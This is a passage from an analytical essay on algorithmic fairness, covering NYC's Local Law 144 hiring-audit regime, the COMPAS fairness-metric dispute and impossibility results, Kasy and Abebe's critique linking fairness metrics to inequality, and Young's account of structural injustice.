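Hagendorff argued in a 2021 paper that such techniques can increase the collection of sensitive data, because they open up sources that privacy concerns had kept closed. He also objected that they rest on the idea of people controlling their own information, whereas newer theories of group and predictive privacy deal with what others can infer from data about similar people. Both objections apply to the tenants, who might have refused to answer a plain questionnaire.

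Hagendorff also argued that information is sensitive mainly because other people will mistreat those who disclose it, so ethicists should worry less about inferences and more about intolerance. This is harder to accept as advice, since someone with a stigmatised illness needs protection before society becomes tolerant. The argument also doesn't fit late rent, which landlords dislike for financial reasons rather than out of intolerance. Hagendorff's remark that decision-makers rely more on crude group averages when they know less about an individual fits this case better. A landlord who could see each tenant's payment record would have less reason to charge by district, so protecting the late payers' privacy partly harms the tenants who paid on time.

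### Explaining a decision and justifying it

People want explanations partly so that they can challenge bad decisions. Engineers commonly narrow this concern to whether a person can see which inputs led to the result. They may build a simple model that imitates the complicated one, or change one input at a time and record how much the output changes. They can then test an explanation by checking how well it predicts what the system does.

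Suppose the landlord's software starts every applicant at 100 points, subtracts 15 for each late payment and 20 for living in a district where late payment is common, and rejects anyone below 75. An applicant from such a district with one late payment scores 65 and is rejected. The landlord can easily give a complete explanation: the applicant would have passed with 80 points if they had no late payments, or with 85 if they had the same record and an address outside such districts. But this explanation does not establish that the address should count. The landlord would have to defend that separately, perhaps by showing that the address predicts unpaid rent and that no fairer information was available.

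Hagendorff also points out that knowing how a system reached a decision does not justify deciding that way. Hagendorff doubts that explainability has value in itself, since people want explanations for the sake of fairness, trust or control. When researchers insist that AI in criminal justice or lending must be explainable, they imply that using AI there is legitimate once it meets that requirement.

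The paper also argues, less convincingly, that a fully explainable system would be redundant because people who knew enough to judge its reasons could make the decision themselves. But checking a reason is often much easier than finding it, and a bank that agrees with every rule in its software may still want the software to apply those rules to 50,000 applications.

Explanations remain useful because it is hard to challenge a justification without knowing the reasons. An applicant who learns that the address lowered their score by 20 points can dispute that rule, while one who is given no explanation will probably blame the late payment. The dispute then needs to reach someone with the authority to change the rule.

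### Accountability and New York's hiring law

To be accountable in the ordinary sense, an organisation must answer to someone who can question it, judge the answer and impose a penalty. Engineers can't build an outside body with these powers into software, so organisations instead produce records of how they built and tested a system, then an audit of its results, then a published summary of the audit. All of these could help a court or regulator that wanted to hold the organisation to account, but producing them doesn't create a body with the power to do so.

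AI ethics guidelines usually lack legal force. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics*, points out that no settled rules determine who may issue them or what happens to those who ignore them. Alpsancar contrasts this with medicine, where practitioners share professional norms and work under strict regulation, and where it is usually clear which doctor prescribed a drug. By contrast, many firms may contribute to one AI system, and the same scoring program can be used for advertising, lending or hiring.

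New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary on its website. Employers must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Those candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

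The core of the audit is a fairness metric, the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 per cent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 per cent. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

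One ratio in the city's example does fall below 0.8, at 0.79 for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have brought it to 0.90, so the figure means little. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do. The exemption makes statistical sense, but it tends to exclude the same groups repeatedly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found that auditors frequently gave no ratios for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

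A good impact ratio doesn't show that a tool can identify good workers. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1. Burrows (2026), who formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces civil rights law in workplaces, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under that law is whether it measures what the job requires. The impact ratio doesn't show this. The required categories also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can ignore disability and age.

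The data behind the ratios also vary in quality. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on made-up applicants, including some whose scores came from a random number generator. More often, auditors used real data but could pool it across employers and jobs, so an employer might rely on an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data.

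Pooling results across jobs can hide racial disparities within each job. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for an office job, and the reverse for a warehouse job. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but across both jobs the tool selects 100 of 200 people from each group, so the ratio is 1.00. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

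Many employers may never need an audit, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as job-seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues verified 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up message, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer uses a tool within the law's scope, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The sample came largely from employers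 that hire Cornell University graduates, and other parts of the job market may differ.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those audits were below 0.8. This probably reflects which audits employers publish more than how the tools perform. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures differ less than they seem to, because an audit usually contains many ratios and a small group can produce a low one by chance. More seriously, 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

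Employers have a good reason to keep a bad result private, because Local Law 144 preserves candidates' right to sue under other laws, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence in a lawsuit. A fine of $1,500 a day may seem tolerable compared with that risk, especially if enforcement is unlikely.

New York City has so far done little to enforce its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Hoodline (2026) reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in the period under review, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance. A council bill introduced afterwards would create an office with an online complaint portal. In August 2026 the Washington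 Legal Foundation (2026) was still warning of gaps in enforcement.

This may be changing. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Federal policy has moved the other way. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. If the doctrine weakens, employers will have less to fear from a poor audit.

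Critics can fairly cite Local Law 144 as a case where measurement replaced accountability. But most of its defects come from drafting and enforcement, and legislators could correct them. They could set a minimum ratio, require employers to file every audit with the city, and have inspectors find out which employers use which tools. The impact ratio would still be a narrow measure, but it would help a regulator hold employers to account, much as emissions tests do with carmakers.

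### Five abstraction traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues gave a general account of such losses in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Programmers habitually use abstraction to keep large programs manageable. They treat part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. The group, which included computer scientists who had worked on fair algorithms, argued that this habit misleads people pursuing social goals such as fairness. They named five traps, illustrated here with hiring.

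- The framing trap is to model only part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair. An audit may cover the software's selections while a manager goes on to reject the people it selected.
- The portability trap is to move a tool into a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. A program that learned to rank salespeople may do badly, or do harm, when an employer uses it to rank nurses.
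- The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of a social idea. People also judge fairness by how an employer reached a decision and whether they could contest it, and they disagree about what it requires.
- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new technology changes the behaviour of the people around it. Applicants may start writing for the software, and managers may stop questioning its scores.
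- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best remedy must involve technology. An employer with few Black applicants might achieve more by advertising elsewhere or paying more.

The list is useful to anyone designing an audit, but it gives little guidance on how much to include. Every analysis leaves something out, so a critic can always point to an omission. An omission matters when correcting it would change the verdict. Someone who judges the tenant survey by its epsilon alone will approve of it, but might not after learning what the landlord plans to do with the result.

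### A satire about murder

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Durbin and Hutson, 2019) takes this kind of omission to its extreme. It is a satire written as a conference paper about an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that turns old people into food. An algorithm finds people who have few social connections and look older than 60, and drones collect them. The researchers' task is to make the system fair, accountable and transparent.

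The engineers begin with fairness. In a test on 900 photographs, the system picks 44.6 per cent of white men to be killed but only 11.2 per cent of African-American women. (Both figures exclude transgender people, whom the researchers count separately.) After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all groups lie between 41.2 and 56.9 per cent. The rate for African-American women rises to 51.1 per cent while the rate for white men stays at 44.6, so the company has reduced the disparity entirely by killing more people in the other groups.

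For accountability, each victim gets ten seconds to object, and those who do can talk to a customer service operator. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them another elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision and the victim's scores, and members of the public can try the model on a website.

The satire shows that passing these tests is not enough to make a system acceptable, since even one imaginary system that passes them and still murders people proves the point. The tests still matter, because a hiring tool with a good purpose can wrong people by failing them. The satire is also not evidence of how often real developers ignore the purpose of what they build. Few defenders of technical standards would call the standards sufficient anyway, and most would expect the police to deal with the drones. Because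 everyone condemns its example, the satire helps little with difficult cases like the cameras in Croydon, where the law permits the system and reasonable people disagree about its purpose.

The satire also damages accountability less than the other two principles. Logan-Nolan hears the appeals against itself and nobody can punish it, so it is not accountable in the ordinary sense. A criminal court with authority over the company would soon stop the plan. The satire undermines a procedural substitute for accountability, which resembles what New York got from Local Law 144.

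In a sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service*, Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) parody pluralistic alignment, the effort to make language models reflect the differing values of many communities. Their imaginary product asks each community whom it would like to kill and matches the preferred rate for every group to within four percentage points. In a footnote, they say seriously that they do not regard all alignment work as evil. They argue that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it allows harmful systems to go ahead.

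## How a system can pass a fairness test while inequality grows

The impact ratio in New York's hiring law compares only how often a tool selects people from each group. Many other fairness metrics also consider outcomes, such as whether the worker performs well, the borrower repays or the defendant stays out of trouble. These metrics seem closer to what most people mean by treating like cases alike. But a system can satisfy them while incomes become more unequal or one group spends longer in jail, and the metrics also conflict with each other.

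### Two tests of a court risk score

Much of the debate grew out of COMPAS, the risk score in ProPublica's 2016 report. Northpointe designed it to predict how likely a defendant was to commit a new crime or miss a court date after release. It gives a score from 1 to 10 for each outcome, based on the defendant's answers to a survey. ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, checked whether police arrested the same people again within two years, and treated any score above 4 as high risk. Figures in Kasy and Abebe (2020), *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, imply the following results for every 100 defendants of each race.

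| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, later rearrested | 38 | 21 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 21 | 14 |
| Not flagged, later rearrested | 14 | 19 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 27 | 46 |

ProPublica and Northpointe assessed COMPAS using different calculations, both of them correct. ProPublica looked at the defendants whom police did not arrest again. COMPAS had flagged 21 of the 48 Black defendants in this group (44 per cent) but only 14 of the 60 white defendants (23 per cent). Northpointe looked at the defendants COMPAS had flagged. Police rearrested 38 of the 59 Black defendants in that group (64 per cent) and 21 of the 35 white defendants (60 per cent), so a flag predicted rearrest about equally well for Black and white defendants.

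Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, stated the two standards formally. Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which requires the people selected from each group to have the same average value of the predicted quality. For COMPAS, this means that flagged defendants of each race must have the same chance of rearrest (Pr again means probability):

Pr(rearrested, given flagged and Black) = Pr(rearrested, given flagged and white)

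ProPublica's complaint was about error rates. Equal error rates require the same share of false alarms among people who are not rearrested, and the same share of misses among people who are:

Pr(flagged, given Black and not rearrested) = Pr(flagged, given white and not rearrested)

Pr(not flagged, given Black and rearrested) = Pr(not flagged, given white and rearrested)

### Why a score cannot pass both

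Chouldechova linked these quantities in one equation. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that police rearrest. Let PPV be the share of flagged people whom police rearrest, FNR the share of misses and FPR the share of false alarms. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting incorrect flags. Out of 100 defendants, police rearrest 100 × p, and the score flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of those. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV incorrect ones on average. Dividing the number of incorrect flags by the 100 × (1 − p) people who are not rearrested gives the false positive rate.

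Suppose a designer makes PPV and FNR the same for both races. Only p / (1 − p) can then differ, and it is 52/48 for Black defendants in Broward County and 40/60 for white ones. The false positive rate must therefore be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, however the designer adjusts the score. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score produces no false positives, as a perfect predictor would, and COMPAS is far from perfect.

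Kleinberg and two co-authors proved a similar theorem at about the same time. One of them later pointed out in a review, *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, that the result follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on computers. A judge who predicts reoffending unaided faces the same conflict. So failing one of the tests doesn't prove that a designer was careless or prejudiced. People have to decide which complaint matters more, and their interests tend to differ. A judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended worries about being wrongly flagged.

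### Merit as the decision-maker defines it

Kasy, an economist, and Abebe, a computer scientist, think that both sides of this dispute accepted too much. In Kasy and Abebe's model, a decision-maker such as an employer, a court or a university makes a yes-or-no decision W about each person, where W = 1 means yes. Each person has a quality M, which they call "merit". The word implies no praise: M is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as a worker's productivity, a student's grades or a defendant's rearrest. Saying yes has a cost c, such as a wage, and the decision-maker tries to maximise the average of W × (M − c). Predictive parity then requires

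E(M, given W = 1 and group A) = E(M, given W = 1 and group B)

where E means the average. A separate quantity, Y, represents what matters to the people themselves, such as their income or their days in jail.

Suppose that merit is either 0 or 1, and that an employer seeking only profit can predict it perfectly and hires everyone worth more than the wage. Every hire from either group then has a merit of 1, so the employer passes the fairness test of predictive parity. It passes even if one group gets hardly any jobs, and regardless of why that group's members are less productive.

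Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, calls it an "ideological sleight of hand" to substitute owners' interests for those of disadvantaged groups in this way. Kasy imagines a company whose software predicts who will contribute most to profits after a promotion. The software passes over Lakisha because she is likely to have children and Jamal because he is likely to care for elderly relatives, and it promotes their white colleagues. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profits as intended. A court might disagree, but the economist would be applying the definition of bias correctly.

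The argument is weaker when prediction is imperfect, as it always is in practice. Kasy and Abebe acknowledge that an employer who makes the best use of limited information can still violate predictive parity. Enforcing the metric then reduces the employer's profits. Kasy proves that as an employer's profits approach what it would earn if it could observe merit directly, the main fairness metrics come close to being satisfied and stop conflicting. Courts using a score like COMPAS are far from that point, so their choice of metric still matters.

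### Three worked examples

Kasy and Abebe identify three limits of these metrics. The metrics treat inequality as fair if merit explains it. They are also "narrowly bracketed", meaning that they cover only how one algorithm treats people and leave out inequality that already existed between those people. Because they compare groups, they don't measure inequality within each group.

Kasy and Abebe illustrate the point about merit with an employer who at first knows only which group each applicant belongs to. Suppose that 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 80 of the 100 in group B would be productive, and that the wage is half of what a productive worker produces. The average applicant from either group is worth hiring, so everyone gets a job. This violates predictive parity, because the average merit of the hires is 0.6 in group A and 0.8 in group B. The employer then buys a test that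 identifies productive workers perfectly, and stops hiring the other 60. Average merit is now 1 in both groups, which satisfies predictive parity, but 60 people have lost their income.

This result depends on the wage. If the wage were 70 per cent of a productive worker's output, an employer who knew only people's groups would hire everyone in group B and nobody in group A. Introducing the perfect test would then get 60 members of group A into work, while 20 members of group B would lose their jobs. Better prediction can therefore reduce inequality as well as increase it. Kasy and Abebe show only that fairness and equality can move in opposite directions, which is enough for their argument but gives little indication of how often this happens.

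Their example of narrow bracketing concerns affirmative action and involves only four people. The table gives them names. A job adds 1 to anyone's income. Ada and Bola belong to a poorer group and have no other income. Carl and Dora belong to a richer group and each have an income of 1 from elsewhere. Ada and Carl are productive, while Bola and Dora are not. The government pays the employer a subsidy for each hire from the poorer group, which makes it worth hiring Bola.

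| | Group | Productive | Income with subsidy | Income without subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Poorer | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Bola | Poorer | No | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | Richer | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Dora | Richer | No | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | | | 3/16 | 1/2 |

With the subsidy, the hires from the poorer group have an average merit of 1/2 and the only hire from the richer group has a merit of 1, so the hiring is "unfair". If the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer drops Bola and the average merit of hires becomes 1 in both groups. Hiring is now "fair", but the variance of incomes (the average squared distance from the mean) has risen from 3/16 to 1/2. Only Bola's income has changed, and Bola was one of the two poorest people to begin with.

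The government could avoid this outcome by abolishing the subsidy and giving Bola the money directly. That would cost half as much, because the subsidy also pays for Ada, whom the employer would hire anyway. Hiring would pass the test and the variance would stay at 3/16. The example therefore shows that someone who checks only the hiring rule cannot tell whether Bola has an income, not that a society must choose between fair hiring and equal incomes. Bola may also have good reason to prefer a job to a payment, which Young's criticism of purely distributive ideas of justice would support.

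In their example of inequality within groups, a law requires predictive parity. Group A has four people with merits of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and group B has four with merits of 1, 1, 2 and 2. Each person's income equals their merit, plus 1 if they have a job. If an employer hires everyone with a merit of at least 1, the average merit of those hired is 2 in group A and 1.5 in group B. To comply with the law, the employer dismisses the two members of group B with a merit of 1. This makes the averages equal, but it cuts those two people's incomes from 2 to 1, while the other two members of group B still earn 3. The variance of all eight incomes rises from about 1.2 to 1.6. Nobody in group A gains, and the employer loses two profitable workers.

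The three objections do not all apply to every metric. New York's impact ratio does not depend on merit, so an employer cannot satisfy it by arguing that one group is less productive. Kasy accepts that such metrics are partly exempt from the criticism, but they still leave out existing inequality and differences within groups. A tool could select the same share of Black and white applicants while always choosing those from the richest families.

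### The jail-time simulation

Kasy and Abebe also applied their approach to the Broward County data, comparing the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. In an "affirmative action" scenario, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In a "perfect predictability" scenario, they gave a score of 10 to everyone police later rearrested and 1 to everyone else. They then estimated how long each person would have spent in jail.

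| Scenario | Rearrested among flagged, Black / white | Mean days in jail, Black / white | Racial gap in days | Interquartile range in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. But the racial gap in jail time almost doubles, from about 12 days in the affirmative action scenario to about 23 with the actual scores. With perfect prediction the gap stays near 23 days, but the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of defendants, rises from 25 to 60 days. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality both between and within racial groups increases at each step. This is true of inequality overall, but the gap between the races falls slightly in the last step.

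The smaller gap under affirmative action is also less attractive than it looks, because roughly two-thirds of the improvement comes from jailing white defendants for longer. Compared with the actual scores, Black defendants spend about 4 fewer days in jail on average and white defendants about 7 more. Black defendants may not consider the extra jail time for white defendants much of a gain.

The rise in spread under perfect prediction is hard to interpret. The share of defendants with a score above 4 barely changes, but mean jail time rises from 44 to 57 days. This may be because the scenario gives everyone it flags the highest possible score, rather than because its predictions are accurate. The scenario also assumes that judges would respond to a perfect score as they do to a crude one. Some people will see nothing wrong with the wider spread, since it comes from jailing those who go on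 to reoffend and releasing those who do not.

All the jail-time figures rest on a strong causal assumption that, among defendants with the same race, sex, age, criminal history and charge, differences in score were unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. Judges know more than this about a case, including details of the offence that may be associated with a higher score. In slides for a talk, *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) describe the assumption as "Not credible, but useful for illustration." The figures therefore show how a system can pass a fairness test while inequality grows in realistic data, but they are not estimates of what would happen in Broward County.

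Kasy and Abebe turn the method into an audit that others could repeat. The auditor chooses an outcome, a measure of inequality and a population, then estimates how the decision affects each kind of person and adds up the effects of switching algorithms. Inequality can therefore also be measured, though less easily than error rates. Unlike many other critics, Kasy and Abebe object to what engineers measure rather than to their reliance on measurement.

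### Measuring power by who benefits

Kasy and Abebe also ask who chooses an algorithm's goal, and propose a way to measure power from the decisions the algorithm makes. Economists often give each person a welfare weight, the value of an extra pound to that person compared with an extra pound to someone else. They usually choose the weights first and then look for the best policy. Kasy and Abebe start from the actual policy and work out which weights would make it the best one.

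Suppose a training place costs an agency £1,000. It raises a graduate's income by £2,000 and a school-leaver's by £4,000, but the agency gives places only to graduates. A place is worth its cost if the person's gain, multiplied by the weight given to each extra pound they receive, exceeds £1,000. The agency's choice therefore makes sense only if a graduate's weight is above 0.5 and a school-leaver's is below 0.25. The agency acts as if an extra pound for a graduate mattered more than twice as much as one for a school-leaver, though it might never say so or even realise it.

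The measure is useful because it reveals priorities without proof of intent. But it measures only one part of power, which is who benefits. A dictator who spent generously on the poor would give their welfare a high weight while allowing them no say in decisions. An employer who hires productive workers because they are profitable would seem to value their welfare. The agency may also have favoured graduates by mistake, not knowing that school-leavers gained more. The weights do not show who decided the system's purpose or whether the people subject to it could refuse. Kasy and Abebe discuss this control as a matter of who owns the data and the algorithms, but their formula does not capture it.

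### COMPAS without the racial disparity

A simpler test of the fairness approach needs no estimates of income or jail time. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity.

Jailing people for crimes they might commit, which some scholars call precrime, arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge the risk scores used against them. Jailing many people from the same community harms those who remain there, and a tool that appears to work may delay deeper reform. Narayanan does not try to settle whether precrime is legitimate, and complains only that the debate about disparities has drawn attention away from such questions.

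Anyone who would still object to COMPAS if it had no disparities must object to something besides unequal error rates. But this thought experiment does not show that the disparity was unimportant, because a practice can be wrong in itself and worse for falling more heavily on one group. It also leaves out the alternative, in which judges try to predict who will offend without a risk score. Someone who rejects COMPAS as precrime should reject those predictions too. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. An opponent of pretrial detention might reasonably accept a score that kept so many people out of jail.

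Outcomes for defendants also depend on how judges use a score. Narayanan describes Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where introducing a risk assessment helped white defendants more than Black ones. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Testing the score alone would not have revealed this difference.

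Hiring is a real example of narrow bracketing. According to Narayanan, employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build such tools. People with lower incomes therefore bear most of the indignity of performing for a machine. A metric that compares applicants for the same job cannot detect this unfairness, because it arises from which jobs employers use the tools for.

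### A welfare case against the same metrics

Some economists and statisticians reject common fairness metrics without relying on any theory of structural injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, agree with Kasy and Abebe that decisions should be judged by how they affect people's welfare. But they object that enforcing the metrics does too much damage, whereas Kasy and Abebe object that a decision-maker can satisfy them too easily.

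They prefer a threshold rule, which estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treats everyone above the same level of risk alike. For pretrial detention, the best threshold is the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. A threshold of 25 per cent, for example, implies that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. In Broward County, police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for violent offences. A larger share of Black defendants therefore exceeds any threshold, and their false positive rate is higher even though everyone faces the same rule.

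Equalising the false positive rates in these data would require different thresholds, about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white ones. (The 2018 text prints these figures the other way round, but its argument works only in this order.) The court would then detain white defendants whose risk is between 17 and 25 per cent, although detaining them does more harm than good. It would also release Black defendants whose risk is between 25 and 31 per cent. Most victims of any resulting violence would probably come from those defendants' own communities, so on these assumptions both groups would be worse off.

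A medical example avoids some of the controversy over jail, because the decision's harms and benefits both fall on the patient. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, consider screening for diabetes, which benefits patients whose risk is above about 1.5 per cent. At that threshold, screening misses 1.7 per cent of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9 per cent for white patients and 2.5 per cent for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7 per cent. But this seems to help neither group, because some white patients would have a test they did not need and some Asian patients would miss one that would have helped them.

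Corbett-Davies and Goel also describe a case in which an injustice grows while the metric improves. Suppose a court has 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend and detains 40 of them, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. Prosecutors then start charging Black people with minor drug offences and bring in another 100 defendants who would not reoffend, all of whom the court releases. The rate falls to 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent, but the court has detained as many people as before, and 100 more have faced charges. The example illustrates the concern of structural injustice critics very well, although Corbett-Davies and Goel do not share their theory.

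A bank can discriminate even if its credit scores are calibrated. Calibration requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. A bank that wanted to turn away Black applicants could score everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who lived in areas with high default rates.

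In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues extended the argument to college admissions. They proved that several popular definitions of fairness would usually produce a class that was both less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could otherwise admit. They also mentioned a failed 2019 bill in Idaho that would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates, which shows that a legislature might require such a metric.

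The main disagreement with structural critics is about merit. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past social and economic discrimination produced different rates of reoffending, but they think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for recording those differences accurately. They would leave policymakers to reduce the differences by other means. They worry that the records may be inaccurate, since police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so they suggest predicting arrests for violence instead. Kasy and Abebe would reply that even a perfectly accurate record reflects inequalities that society created, and that each decision based on it can make those inequalities larger or smaller.

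The welfare approach does not necessarily favour existing institutions, because its results depend on the values assigned to harms and benefits. Narayanan describes a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents considered jail so harmful that, according to Stevenson and Mayson, no existing risk tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to detain. A threshold rule based on those answers would end risk-based detention, a change about as radical as any that structural critics propose.

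Calculating welfare also does not settle how to share scarce resources. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme of free rides to court in a city where Black residents live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget to maximise appearances produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30 per cent of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides produced 710. When the researchers asked 144 Americans which policy they preferred, only 19 per cent chose the one with the most appearances. Most were willing to accept fewer appearances for a different distribution of rides, but they disagreed about how many fewer.

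### What a defender of metrics can answer

The best reply is that a metric can reveal a problem without being a rule that designers must satisfy. Despite the criticism, Narayanan takes this view of equal error rates. Unequal rates are a reason to look for the cause rather than simply adjust the rates. ProPublica's comparison was useful in this way because it led people to ask what the score was for and who was harmed by its mistakes.

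Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend comparing error rates across racial groups for speech transcription and image analysis, since there is little reason to expect those tasks to be much harder for one race. A large gap probably means the developers used too little data from some groups. The accuracy test of London's face recognition was a reasonable check for this reason, whatever one thinks about where police put the cameras. Gaps in a risk score's error rates are harder to interpret, because the groups may differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs.

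False positives also harm the people wrongly flagged, whatever the court's aims. Chouldechova shows that if a flag leads to a longer penalty, the average racial gap in penalties among people who would not reoffend equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. For example, if a COMPAS flag added 60 days in jail, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would spend on average about 13 more days there than their white counterparts (60 × (0.44 − 0.23)). Corbett-Davies and Goel can explain this gap by the different base rates, but Black defendants would still spend those extra days in jail.

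Hardt and colleagues, quoted in the review of the impossibility theorems, argue that requiring equal error rates encourages designers to collect better data on groups for whom predictions are poor. This is plausible for speech recognition but doubtful for COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured how well a model built on the Broward County data separated people who later reoffended violently from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so worse information about Black defendants cannot explain their higher false positive rate. If the model had separated Black defendants much less well, scoring 0.57, their false positive rate would have matched that of white defendants.

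Attention to discrimination has sometimes brought changes. Narayanan mentions that Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding it was biased against women, and that British police changed a risk tool over concern that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan considers such successes rare and credits them to public scrutiny and legal pressure, but metrics can supply evidence for both.

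A defender can also accept most of what Kasy and Abebe say. Their examples show that fairness metrics are poor measures of inequality, but few people who invented these metrics meant them to measure it, and an auditor could report a measure of inequality as well. Some critics, such as Ben Green, want a larger change. Green would start with the inequality and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. Kasy still sees a use for research on bias, because discrimination is one cause of inequality, and a government that wants to reduce inequality needs to know where to intervene.

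## What structural injustice is and why fair outputs do not remove it

Kasy and Abebe judge an algorithm by what happens to people's incomes or their days in jail. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was more interested in how such inequalities arise, and argued that distributing things more evenly does not always remove the injustice behind them. Her theory was not about algorithms, but other philosophers have since applied it to them.

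### Sandy's search for a home

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, tells the story of Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building in the city centre to turn it into condominiums. At first she sees this as an opportunity, because the building is run-down and her bus commute takes more than three hours a day. But the few flats near the mall are expensive, and most of those she can afford are on the far side of the city. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work, and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which is normal practice. She cannot pay it, so she and her children may become homeless.

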